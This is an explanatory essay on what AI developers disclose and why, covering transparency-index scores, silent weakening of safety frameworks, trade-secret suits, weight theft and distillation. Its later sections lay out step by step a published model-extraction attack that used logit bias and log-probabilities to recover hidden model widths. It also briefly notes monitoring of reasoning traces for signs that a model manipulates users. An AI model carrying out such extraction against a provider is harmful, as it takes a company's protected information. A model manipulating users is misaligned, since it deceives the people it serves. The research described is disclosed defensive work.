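# AI transparency against trade secrets, customer confidentiality and security

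## What can an AI company disclose, and why might it refuse?

AI transparency means making information about an AI system available to people outside the company that built it. This includes what the system consists of, how the company made it, how well it works, and what happens to the data customers put into it. Most of the current dispute concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Developers publish some facts about these models and withhold many others. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scorecard of developers, rates them most opaque about training data, computing power and what happens after release.

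Companies argue that disclosure would let rivals copy their models, leak customers' private information, and show attackers how to break their systems. These are claims about cause and effect, so evidence can support or weaken them.

### What there is to disclose

Disclosure means making information available to someone outside the company. For a single model, a developer could disclose at least ten kinds of thing:

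- The weights are the numbers that the model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model.
- The architecture and size are the plan by which the model's parts connect and the count of its weights.
- The training data are the text, images and other material from which the model learns, whether the developer collected them from the web, bought them or took them from users.
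- The training pipeline is the code, settings and procedures that turn the data into a finished model.
- The computing power is the quantity of calculation that went into training, which depends on how many chips the developer ran, of what type and for how long.
- The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before a user's first message.
- Reasoning traces are the text that some models write while working through a problem, before they give an answer.
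- Safeguards are the measures against misuse, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or filtering what goes in and comes out.
- Test results are measurements of what the model can do and how it fails; developers usually publish a selection in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model.
- The handling of customer data covers what the company stores, for how long, who may read it and whether it goes into training.

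A model is fully transparent if its weights, training data and training pipeline are all public. A company can publish the weights, which lets anyone run and modify the model, without disclosing the training data.

Who receives the information matters as much as what is disclosed. A company may want to inform the public, its customers, regulators or auditors (outside specialists who examine its systems), but not rivals or attackers. A published document is available to all of them, and the company cannot take it back once people have copied it. Much of the practical argument is therefore about selective disclosure, giving chosen information to chosen recipients under conditions. For instance, an auditor might inspect the weights under a confidentiality agreement, or a regulator might receive a full safety plan while the public gets a version with passages removed.

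### Why outsiders want it

People who ask for disclosure want different things, and few need everything. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) compares the AI debate with an older one in computer security and reviews the interested parties. Copyright holders want notice, payment and credit when a company uses their work, so they need to know what is in the training data, but they would have little use for the weights. Buyers need to know first what the seller is promising and then what the product can do, which calls for test results. A hospital or a law firm will also ask where its files go. People whose medical care, bail or custody of a child depends partly on a model's output want some assurance about how it affects them, even though they bought nothing.

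Regulators usually give accountability as the reason for disclosure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish information about their systems and others can check it independently. It named data acquisition, safety and security practices, pre-release testing and post-release effects as areas where outsiders know too little. It also counted competition among the benefits of transparency, though some companies cite competition as a reason to withhold information. Both arguments can be right, because buyers who can compare products push every seller to improve, while a seller whose methods are public loses the lead it paid for.

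A small disclosure can make useful outside research possible. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for how well 13 of the company's models predict text they have not seen, using a sample of OpenAI's own code. Lower scores are better. Two days later Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published an analysis for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, that nobody outside OpenAI could have done without those figures. Scores had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

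The figures also raised questions that only more disclosure could answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it is difficult to compare scores between companies because they depend on a model's training data and how it splits text into units. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the bend in the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but he notes that OpenAI admits the sample of unseen text is small.

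### Why companies refuse

An AI developer spends heavily to find out what works. Many of its experiments fail, and knowing which ones failed is also worth money. A rival who could read the training pipeline would learn what works without paying for the experiments, and a rival who had the weights would not need to train a model at all. The argument for secrecy is that if this always happened, nobody would fund the experiments, and there would be less to disclose.

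Trade secret law protects this interest. The federal definition, in the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), requires the owner to have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret. The information must also have economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. This definition is broad. According to Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, architecture, training data, system prompts, computing power, testing procedures and even the fact that a company is pursuing some capability can qualify.

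Trade secret protection has limits, however. Publishing the information ends the protection, but sharing it with an auditor who has promised confidentiality need not. Reverse engineering and independent discovery are lawful, so a rival who works out a method from the finished product has not misappropriated it. The information must also be valuable because people who could use it don't know it, so on a plain reading, a fact that would merely embarrass the company does not qualify. Hattingh notes that trade secret status often becomes certain only when the parties argue it in court. Until then, a company has a strong incentive to treat a doubtful secret as a real one.

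Confidentiality protects a company's customers, who type contracts, source code and medical histories into these systems on the understanding that strangers will not read them. Publishing the conversations would break that understanding. A model can also retain pieces of its training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, describes how an attacker may extract passages of that data, establish whether it included a particular record (membership inference), or infer general properties of the whole collection. Some of these attacks can succeed even when the developer used cryptography to protect the data during training. So if a company has trained on customers' material, releasing the weights may expose some of it, and the customers harmed had no say in the release. This is a strong reason to guard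 the data but a much weaker reason to withhold the rules for handling it, since a company can state how long it keeps conversations without revealing any of them.

A company may also refuse to disclose details of a model for security reasons, because what attackers can do depends on what they can see. One kind of attack uses an adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. For instance, a few stickers on a stop sign can make a car's vision software classify it as a speed limit sign. An attacker with white-box access can inspect the model's weights and internal activity to calculate which small changes to the image push the output furthest towards the wrong answer, then make those changes and repeat until the model fails. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, and must estimate the useful changes from those outputs.

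An attacker without full access to a model can still use a transfer attack. The attacker trains a substitute, or surrogate, model, uses full access to it to prepare the attack, and then tries the attack on the real target, hoping that both models make the same mistake. Vassilev and colleagues also recognise "gray-box" cases, such as when an attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. Partial disclosure can put attackers in that position.

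The case for secrecy is that each published detail saves attackers some work, and describing the safeguards shows them what to get around. Hall and colleagues, who argue for transparency, grant that keeping a well-built system secret may make its flaws harder to find, but they object to relying on secrecy. This distrust goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher system should remain secure even if it fell into enemy hands.

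### The GPT-4 report

OpenAI used two of these arguments in March 2023 to justify withholding details of GPT-4. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the model's scores on dozens of examinations and includes a long system card on its risks, but devotes only a few lines to how the company made the model. It describes GPT-4 as a Transformer, the usual design for language models, trained to predict text from public and licensed data and then adjusted using human feedback. OpenAI declined to give further details of the architecture, size, hardware, computing power, dataset construction or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". One graph shows how accurately the company had predicted GPT-4's performance from smaller training runs, but it expresses computing power as a fraction of GPT-4's own total, so it doesn't reveal how much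 OpenAI used.

OpenAI did not say which reason applied to which item. Its chief scientist at the time, Ilya Sutskever, told the Fortune journalist Jeremy Kahn that the secrecy was mainly due to "a competitive environment" and that he expected safety to become a reason for limiting such information as models grew more capable (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe…’*). His safety concern was about harmful capabilities, and so about other people learning to build dangerous models, rather than about protecting GPT-4 against attack.

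OpenAI did not give customer confidentiality as a reason for refusing, although another OpenAI researcher told Kahn that feedback from ChatGPT users had helped to refine the model. In the same passage as the refusal, OpenAI said it planned to give more technical detail to selected third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

OpenAI also withheld the raw reasoning traces of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. When it introduced the model in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the traces instead. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives competitive advantage as one reason. A rival could use the full traces for distillation, which means training its own model on o1's output. Another reason had nothing to do with trade secrets, customer confidentiality or security. OpenAI wanted the option of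 monitoring the traces for signs that the model was manipulating users. For that to work, it could not train the model to keep its reasoning presentable, and it did not want to show users reasoning that might be unpresentable.

By November 2026 OpenAI was citing safety as a reason to publish. Pachocki acknowledged that his figures gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but judged that the urgency of shared safety measures across the industry outweighed this. The figures measure progress without explaining how to achieve it, so publishing them presumably hurt OpenAI's competitive position less than publishing the details it withheld in 2023 would have. Still, OpenAI had listed both safety and competition as reasons to withhold those details, whereas Pachocki weighed safety against competition.

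Each ground for refusal is more plausible for some items than for others. In the table, "yes" means that publishing the item could cause the harm in a recognisable way, not necessarily that secrecy prevents it. The commercial ground applies to every item, though only weakly to some. The confidentiality ground depends almost entirely on whether the item contains customers' material.

| Item | Rivals would copy it | Customers' information would leak | Attackers would learn from it |
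|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes: a rival could run the model at once | Only if the company trained on customer data | Yes: they give white-box access |
| Architecture and size | Yes | No | Weakly: they help in building a surrogate |
| Training data | Yes: selection and cleaning are costly | Only if they include customer data | Partly: they help in building a surrogate |
| Training pipeline | Yes: it spares a rival the failed experiments | No | Partly: it helps in building a surrogate or a dangerous model |
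| Computing power | Weakly: it reveals scale and cost | No | No |
| System prompt | Weakly: it is easy to copy but also easy to write | Only if it contains a customer's own instructions or data | Yes: it reveals the rules to get around |
| Reasoning traces | Yes: they are material for distillation | Yes, where they repeat what a customer typed | Partly: they may show how the model decides to refuse |
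| Safeguards | Weakly | No | Yes: they show what to evade |
| Test results | Weakly: methods may be valuable, scores less so | Only if the tests used customer conversations | Partly: they may reveal unrepaired flaws |
| Handling of customer data | Weakly | No for the rules; yes for the records | Partly: technical details may show where the data are |

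## How much do AI companies disclose, and do their reasons explain the gaps?

If companies withhold information because they fear copying, leaks or attacks, they should disclose least where those harms are likely. The best data for checking this come from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no criteria worth one point each. Thirty-four criteria concern what went into a company's flagship model, such as training data, computing power, energy and money. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its architecture, tests and safeguards, and 36 concern what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how long the company keeps their data. To earn a point for licensed training data, for example, a company must name its five largest sources. When a contract forbids disclosure, the researchers generally still award the point if the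 company is clear about the contract.

Stanford CRFM, the centre that runs *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), asked 23 companies to report on their own practices. Seven (30%) did so, compared with 74% the year before, according to the index's results page. Ten did not take part. One of these said it was not an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency did not suit companies that sell to businesses, and another said its team was too busy. The other six were too important to leave out, so the researchers wrote their reports from public documents, using an AI agent to help with the search.

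Two researchers scored every criterion independently. They agreed 89% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then had a week to respond, and this stage raised scores by almost ten points on average.

| Company | Score | Public weights? | Customers | Who wrote the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Yes | Businesses | Company |
| Writer | 72 | No | Businesses | Company |
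| AI21 Labs | 66 | Yes | Businesses | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | No | Both | Researchers |
| Google | 41 | No | Both | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | No | Businesses | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | No | Both | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Yes | Both | Researchers |
| Meta | 31 | Yes | Consumers | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | Yes | Both | Researchers |
| Mistral | 18 | No | Both | Researchers |
| Midjourney | 14 | No | Consumers | Researchers |
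| xAI | 14 | No | Both | Researchers |

### Why the average fell

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. Stricter criteria account for some of the latest fall, but it is hard to say how much, because the researchers give no 2025 scores on the old criteria. They kept only nine criteria unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. Several of the adapted criteria are harder to meet. For example, a company used to earn a point for clearly describing several things its model could do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

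The change in the list of companies matters at least as much. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) average 21.5 points, and without them the 2025 average would be 49. The nine companies with scores in both years fell by only five or six points on average, though some scores moved much more in both directions. Under the new criteria, IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72, while OpenAI fell from 49 to 35, Meta from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, which probably lowered its score.

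Some of the decline is real, though. In 2024, AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data and OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power, but neither did so in 2025. Meta had said how many chips it used for an earlier model. For Llama 4, it gave the total hours of chip time but not the number of chips, and it published no technical report.

The 2025 average was still the latest figure in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a broader annual survey of the field. Its chapter *Research and Development* finds that the most capable models are now the least transparent. For several of the systems that took the most resources to train, the developers, including OpenAI, no longer disclose the training code, number of weights, dataset size or training time.

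### Do the three reasons fit the gaps?

Companies that sell only to businesses disclose the most, even though they handle other firms' contracts and source code and owe them strong promises of secrecy. If confidentiality explained much of the secrecy, they should disclose the least. The four in the index average 68 points, against 30 for companies that sell to both businesses and consumers and about 23 for the two that sell to consumers. Amazon is the exception, scoring just below the overall average. One scoring rule helps these companies, because a developer that lacks some information can earn the point by saying so and naming who has it. IBM and Writer say they know little about how their customers use their models. But the business sellers' lead is widest on what went into the model, where they earn about five times as many points as the others.

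The likely explanation is that business buyers ask for the information. A company that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of that model's risks, so it wants to know what data the model was trained on and how it was tested. Confidentiality could justify a few of the gaps, such as a refusal to name the five largest business customers or government contracts. It cannot justify withholding the rules for handling data, yet the privacy policies of Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI do not explain whether or how the company removes a user's data from its training data when the user asks for deletion.

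Trade secrecy fits the pattern better, because by outside estimates the developers that used the most computing power to train their models disclose the least about how much they used. IBM put the total cost of its model at $10 million and Writer put its own at $7–8 million, far less than the leading developers spend. A company without a large technical lead loses less by publishing, so IBM's and Writer's high scores don't prove that OpenAI or Google could publish the same information without losing more.

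Google also gives a more careful reason than most companies for not publishing the computing power it used. It says a rival could combine that figure with the number of weights, the architecture and a summary of the training data. The arithmetic supports this. For an ordinary Transformer, the number of calculations in training is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that the model reads. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed 6 × 10²³ calculations and 1.2 trillion tokens. Anyone can divide the first figure by six times the second to estimate that the model has about 80 billion weights.

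A fact that looks harmless can be informative to a rival that can combine it with others, and a company cannot be sure what its rivals already know. This is a reason to withhold one or two of the linked figures, but Google withholds nearly all of them. It earned none of the points for basic information about the model and only one of the nine for computing power, which it got for naming its provider.

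The same reasoning explains part of the gap in environmental disclosure. Ten of the 13 companies disclose nothing about the energy use, carbon emissions or water use of training. A rival who knew the energy use and the type of chip could reasonably estimate the computing power. Carbon and water figures reveal less, because they also depend on the local electricity supply and the cooling system. Meta, which competes with the companies that published nothing, published an estimate of 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent for Llama 4. Google's explanation for the gap, that there is no standard method of measurement, is unrelated to secrecy.

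Security explains less of the gap than one might expect. To meet one criterion, a company must disclose what it does to stop thieves from copying its model weights. Eight of the 13 companies meet it, including Anthropic and Google, which both cite security when they withhold other information. Some of the eight provided information they had not published before. A general description is enough to meet the criterion, so the result doesn't show that companies could safely publish the details of their defences. Google has a more specific worry that attackers who know where its training data come from could plant harmful material there (data poisoning). That is a reason to withhold sources the company will use again, but not the size of the dataset or the mix of languages in it.

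Trade secrets, customer confidentiality and security do not explain every gap. Twelve companies publish tests of their models' abilities, but only four published results from pre-release risk tests when they released their models. The methods are similar, so a rival would learn about as much from either kind of test. Good ability scores help to sell a model, whereas a published risk may help someone who later sues the company. No company discloses how much its training data overlap with the questions in its published tests. A large overlap would mean that the model had seen the answers in advance, and a rival would learn very little from the percentage about how to build a model.

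### Lawsuits and the lack of reward

Training data are among the most closely guarded items. Eight companies earn none of the five points for describing them, and only IBM names the sources it licenses. The index's researchers suggest that copyright litigation is one cause. Copyright holders could use a list of sources to identify whom to sue and to support their claims. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case. The researchers don't report any company citing litigation as a reason for withholding this information, so the explanation remains an inference about motive.

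The inference is still reasonable. A company that feared only imitation would guard its costly methods for selecting and cleaning data more closely than the names of well-known public sources. IBM advertises its models by noting that some others were trained on pirated data. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), it is also the only company that gives outsiders such as auditors access to its training data and enough detail to replicate that data. A developer confident of its legal position has less to lose from such disclosure.

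Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable models with downloadable weights and found that none came with the full account of training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires. Anyone can already download these models, so fear that someone will copy the current model cannot explain the gap. The developers may be protecting their method for the next model or avoiding lawsuits, but the outside evidence does not show which.

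Another explanation is that most companies gain little from openness. Five of the largest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all score between 31 and 46. The researchers suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. Preparing a report also takes work. Companies that prepared their own average 54 points, while those whose reports the researchers wrote average 25. Part of that difference arises because only the companies could supply some of the information, and part probably arises because secretive companies don't volunteer to prepare a report.

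### What a score cannot show

Companies have fair objections to treating the index as a measure of good conduct. It counts what a company has made public, so a company that describes a poor practice scores higher than one that keeps quiet about a good one. A published change log counts for as much as a full list of data sources. Companies mostly earn nothing for information they give only to a regulator or an auditor, even where that would be the sensible way to share it. OpenAI has published material on how its models affect users' mental health, but it matches no criterion. The researchers also gave companies sample answers, which IBM's reports follow closely, so a high score partly reflects a company's willingness to fill in the form.

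Readers also can't tell from a low score why a company withheld information. Anthropic gave the same answer for 27 criteria, saying that the information is proprietary and withheld "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". This may be true of all 27, but outsiders can't judge that from a single sentence covering so many different items. Google's reasons vary from item to item, so outsiders can at least examine and dispute them.

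### Unannounced changes to safety promises

The index records whether a company publishes a document, but not how the document later changes. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) studied such changes in safety frameworks, in which developers say which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. Laws in California and the EU now rely on these documents. Zhu collected the public versions from 12 developers and compared 12 pairs of successive versions from the seven that had revised theirs, tracking 710 commitments. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how binding it was, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a result. Zhu then checked whether readers would learn of the change from the company's own account of the revision, such as a change log or blog post.

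In the eight pairs where the company published an account of its revisions, the account failed to identify 252 of 392 material changes (64%). This strict count includes 134 changes where the account mentioned the general kind of commitment but not what had happened to it. The accounts did not mention the other 118 (30% of all material changes) at all. The remaining four pairs all belong to xAI, which published no account of any revision.

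Some of the changes are significant. Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold as AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from its 2020–2024 rate. The new version omits both the number and the dates, and the company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its definitions. OpenAI had committed to keep enabling outside research and government access. It made this optional and didn't include the change among the 12 items in its change log.

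Across all 12 pairs, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Developers also added 173 new commitments, and with those included, weakenings are just under half of all changes. Weakenings were more often silent than strengthenings (70% against 52%). On the lenient count the difference nearly disappears (33% against 30%), so companies seem to mention both about equally often but describe weakenings more vaguely.

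These figures depend on judgement. A version of Claude, which is made by one of the companies under study, did the first round of coding, and Zhu reviewed the disputed cases. No second person coded the texts independently. Two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50 and often disagreed about whether to code an item as "announced" or "partly announced", although their overall rates came within about six points of Zhu's. People who write change logs also tend to describe themes and leave out details, so an omission doesn't prove concealment.

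Trade secrecy, confidentiality and security cannot explain these omissions, because both versions had been public and anyone who kept the old one could compare them. A company can easily avoid the problem by publishing a redline, a copy with every alteration marked. Anthropic did this for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, in which, by the strict count, 58 of 86 material changes were silent.

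## Does secrecy stop competitors from copying a model?

Fear of rivals fits what companies withhold better than the other two reasons they give. But secrecy helps a company only if rivals cannot get the same information another way. They can hire its engineers, steal its weights, or pay for access to the model and learn from its answers.

### What secrecy pays for and what it costs

The commercial case for secrecy is that nobody would pay for research that rivals could freely copy. Suppose a company spends $100 million finding a better way to train models, and a rival who reads about the method can adopt it for $1 million. Both then have equally good models, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running them, and the first company never recovers its $100 million. The philosopher Nick Bostrom traced this argument to the economists Joseph Schumpeter and Kenneth Arrow in *Strategic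 Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). On this view, a temporary monopoly makes buyers pay more today but funds inventions that benefit them later.

Some research would still be profitable without secrecy, as Bostrom points out. Copying takes time, so an inventor has a head start even after publishing. The inventor may also own something that the idea makes more valuable. His example is a mining company that works out how to extract its own hard-to-reach ore and profits even if other mines use the same technique. An AI company with many chips is in a similar position when it finds a way to use them better. Firms also do research to keep the skills they need to understand other people's research. And secrecy makes hiring harder, since researchers build their reputations by publishing and prefer employers who let them.

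Secrecy also wastes effort, because laboratories that don't share results repeat experiments that others have already seen fail. It can also entrench the largest developers. Suppose a breakthrough takes two separate discoveries, and a group's small chance of making each one is proportional to its size. A group twice as large is about four times as likely to succeed if every group has to make both discoveries itself, but only twice as likely to win if everyone publishes and the winner only has to add the last discovery. Bostrom makes the general version of this point, but adds that once everybody has the same algorithms, the differences between developers come from computing power and data, and money buys computing power.

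Bostrom's main worry about openness is that it could keep the leading developer from pausing to make an advanced system safe. If publication keeps all the developers close together, a leader that stops for six months would lose its lead to someone less careful. Secrecy would then benefit the public as well as protect profits, but only where it gives the leader a real lead.

He reached no general conclusion on whether mandatory openness would speed up or slow down progress, though he thought a single developer's decision to publish more would probably speed it up. His analysis is theoretical, and he wrote it when the leading companies regularly published their methods, so it mostly concerns small changes from a high level of openness, whereas companies now start from a much lower one. The incentive argument also assumes that secrecy works. If well-funded rivals learn the secret anyway, the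 company loses its head start, while academics, small firms and customers still lack the information.

### Engineers who change employers

An engineer who leaves a company knows what worked there and what failed. The law forbids departing staff from passing on trade secrets but lets them use their general skill, and the two are hard to separate when that skill is training language models.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that employees who left for OpenAI had taken source code and other secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but let xAI amend it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports that, in her view, xAI had pointed to eight employees who left at around the same time but not to any misconduct by OpenAI. The new complaint focused on a presentation that one engineer, Xuechen Li,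 gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI alleged that OpenAI was behind in some of the training techniques Li understood, and that it wanted secrets related to xAI's Grok 4 model.

Lin dismissed this version on 15 June 2026 and gave xAI no further chance to amend it. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), she held that employers routinely ask candidates about past work, and that such questions were not grounds to infer that OpenAI had pushed Li to reveal anything confidential. OpenAI says Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets. xAI is suing Li separately, and he denies wrongdoing.

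The ruling leaves open whether OpenAI received any of xAI's secrets. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* explains that Lin found xAI had failed to plausibly allege that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information, so the case ended before anyone tried the facts. The litigator Sarah Tishler, whose comments appear in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*, says that downloaded files alone are not enough. The company suing must show that its rival received the secrets and used them. That is hard to prove when the rival keeps its own methods secret too.

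Apple sued OpenAI on 10 July 2026, alleging that OpenAI and two former Apple employees took trade secrets about its hardware. One of them, Tang Yew Tan, is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, according to the South China Morning Post's *Apple sues OpenAI for stealing trade secrets* (2026). OpenAI says it knows of no evidence that the complaint has merit, and the defendants have agreed to a forensic inspection, according to The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026).

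OpenAI also argues that Apple did not protect its secrets well enough. If so, the secrets would fail the legal test of "reasonable measures", though the attorney consulted for AppleInsider's *It's not our fault if you can't keep trade secrets* (2026) doubted that this would help OpenAI much. Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple* describes a similar accusation that OpenAI made in October, that a former employee gave Apple files about an unreleased AI product. OpenAI asked for time to investigate and perhaps file counterclaims. Both companies' claims remain allegations, and Apple's claims concern consumer devices, so they provide little evidence about whether rivals can copy a model.

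### Theft of the weights

A thief who has the weights does not need the engineers' knowledge. If a model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte, the whole file is a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research institute RAND listed 38 ways of stealing such a file, including bribing staff and exploiting unknown software flaws. It also defined five security levels by the attackers a company could probably stop:

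1. amateurs;
2. professional hackers looking for easy targets;
3. criminal syndicates and the company's own insiders;
4. the ordinary operations of the most capable state cyber agencies;
5. the same agencies' top-priority operations.

Employees are a source of risk. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Yusuf Mahmood told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese companies and state-backed operatives were using increasingly aggressive methods, including theft and espionage. If he is right, the leading companies need the protection of the fourth and fifth levels.

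Weights stay secret because few people can copy them and the company watches for large transfers out of its network. Refusing to publish the model's size or its data sources adds almost nothing to that protection. Announcing a low security level could invite thieves, so a company can reasonably repair a weakness before publishing it, but that risk doesn't justify keeping the level from an auditor.

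### Working out part of a model from its answers

A rival can also try to recover a model's weights by querying its public interface, which is called model extraction. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered a small part of several OpenAI models this way.

A model first turns the prompt into a list of numbers called the hidden vector, **h**. The length of that list is the model's width. The last layer then multiplies **h** by a matrix, **W**, which is the same for every prompt. The result, **W** × **h**, gives every word in the vocabulary a score, and the model converts these scores into probabilities.

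A toy model might have a width of 2 and a vocabulary of five words. Each word has a row of two numbers in the matrix. The model scores a word by multiplying the first number in the word's row by the first number in the hidden vector, multiplying the two second numbers, and adding the products.

| Word | Row of the matrix | Score, prompt A: hidden vector (1, 2) | Score, prompt B: hidden vector (3, 1) | Score, prompt C: hidden vector (5, 0) |
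|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| fish | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| bird | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| horse | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 5 |

An outsider sees only the five scores that each prompt yields. The scores for prompt C are exactly twice those for prompt B minus those for prompt A. The column of scores for any further prompt would also be a mixture of the first two columns, even though five scores could in principle vary in five independent ways. The rank of a table is the smallest number of columns that can be mixed to produce all the others. Here the rank is 2, which equals the width the company was hiding.

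The same method works on a real model if the attacker collects slightly more lists of scores than the model's width. The researchers tested it on Pythia-1.4B, a public model with a width of 2,048. Each new list added something independent until they had 2,048 lists. Later lists were mixtures of earlier ones, apart from small errors caused by computer rounding. The researchers looked for the point where new lists added little beyond this error and estimated a width of 2,047. Their estimates were within one of the true width for five of six public models.

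Commercial services did not show customers all the scores, so the researchers had to reconstruct them. OpenAI's interface gave the logarithms of the probabilities of the five most likely words. It also let customers add a bonus, called a logit bias, to the scores of words they chose. The researchers gave four words a bonus large enough to push them into the top five, alongside the word that already ranked first. Each logarithm is the word's score, including any bonus, minus a quantity that is the same for every word in that response. Subtracting the first-ranked word's logarithm from a boosted word's logarithm removes that quantity, and subtracting the bonus leaves the true difference between the two words' scores. The researchers could then repeat this with the next four words.

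The attack was cheap. Finding the width cost about $1 for ada and $2 for babbage, two older and smaller OpenAI models, and $200 and $800 for two versions of GPT-3.5. OpenAI confirmed that every width was correct. With more queries, the researchers also recovered the whole last layer of ada for $4 and of babbage for $12. They recovered these layers only up to an unknown transformation, because different matrices can produce the same scores. In the toy model, for example, doubling every number in the matrix and halving every hidden vector leaves the scores unchanged. The researchers estimated that extracting the last layers of the two GPT-3.5 versions would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but they did not do it, to protect the weights.

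Carlini and colleagues told OpenAI, Google and other affected providers about the attack before publishing, and OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to prevent it or make it more expensive. The researchers had suggested several ways to do this, such as refusing any query that asks for both a bonus and the probabilities, because having both makes the attack ten times cheaper. A provider could also replace the bonus with a list of forbidden words or add noise to the scores. Each change makes the service less useful to honest customers, some of whom use the bonus to control a model's wording.

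The attack reached only one layer, and the researchers saw no obvious way to extend it to the layers beneath, which do not combine their inputs in such a simple way. So it did not offer a way to make a working copy. It did reveal the model's width, which companies guard and which is a good guide to total size. OpenAI had refused to publish GPT-4's size a year earlier, and GPT-4's interface had the same weakness. OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish the widths of the GPT-3.5 models, although before the fix anyone who thought of the method could have learned them for a few hundred dollars.

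### Training on a rival's answers

A rival rarely needs the original weights. Carlini and colleagues distinguish a copy that behaves like the original on every input from one that performs as well on some kind of task. Distillation is a way to make the second type of copy, which is usually what a competitor wants. The developer of the new model, the "student", writes a large set of questions and sends them to a stronger model, the "teacher". The developer then discards the bad answers and trains the student to predict the rest word by word. The student can have completely different weights, size and architecture from the teacher.

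Even a small number of a model's answers can help competitors train their own. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries the findings of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In one project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal is being able to use the result of one expensive query repeatedly. In a later project, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents, then trained a smaller model to do the planning.

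Reasoning traces make better training material than answers alone. A model trained only on the answer to a mathematics problem must work out the method itself, while a trace shows it how to divide up the problem, which approach to drop and how to check the result. This is one reason OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's traces. A summary lets customers follow the main argument but leaves out most of the steps another model would learn from.

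Hiding the traces makes distillation harder but doesn't prevent it. OpenAI was already hiding o1's traces when the Shanghai researchers collected its answers. A rival can also ask a model to explain its method as part of the answer, and a model that refused to explain anything would be a poor product. Hiding the traces also harms customers, because someone who sees only a summary is less likely to notice where the reasoning went wrong.

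Distillation is not illegal in itself, and developers widely use it, often on their own models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using their models' output to build competitors, but a company has to find the offenders before it can enforce its terms. According to Lawfare, Anthropic said in February 2026 that Chinese laboratories had exchanged 16 million messages with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 messages per account, which a busy programmer could exceed. Google described a smaller campaign of 100,000 queries.

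### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

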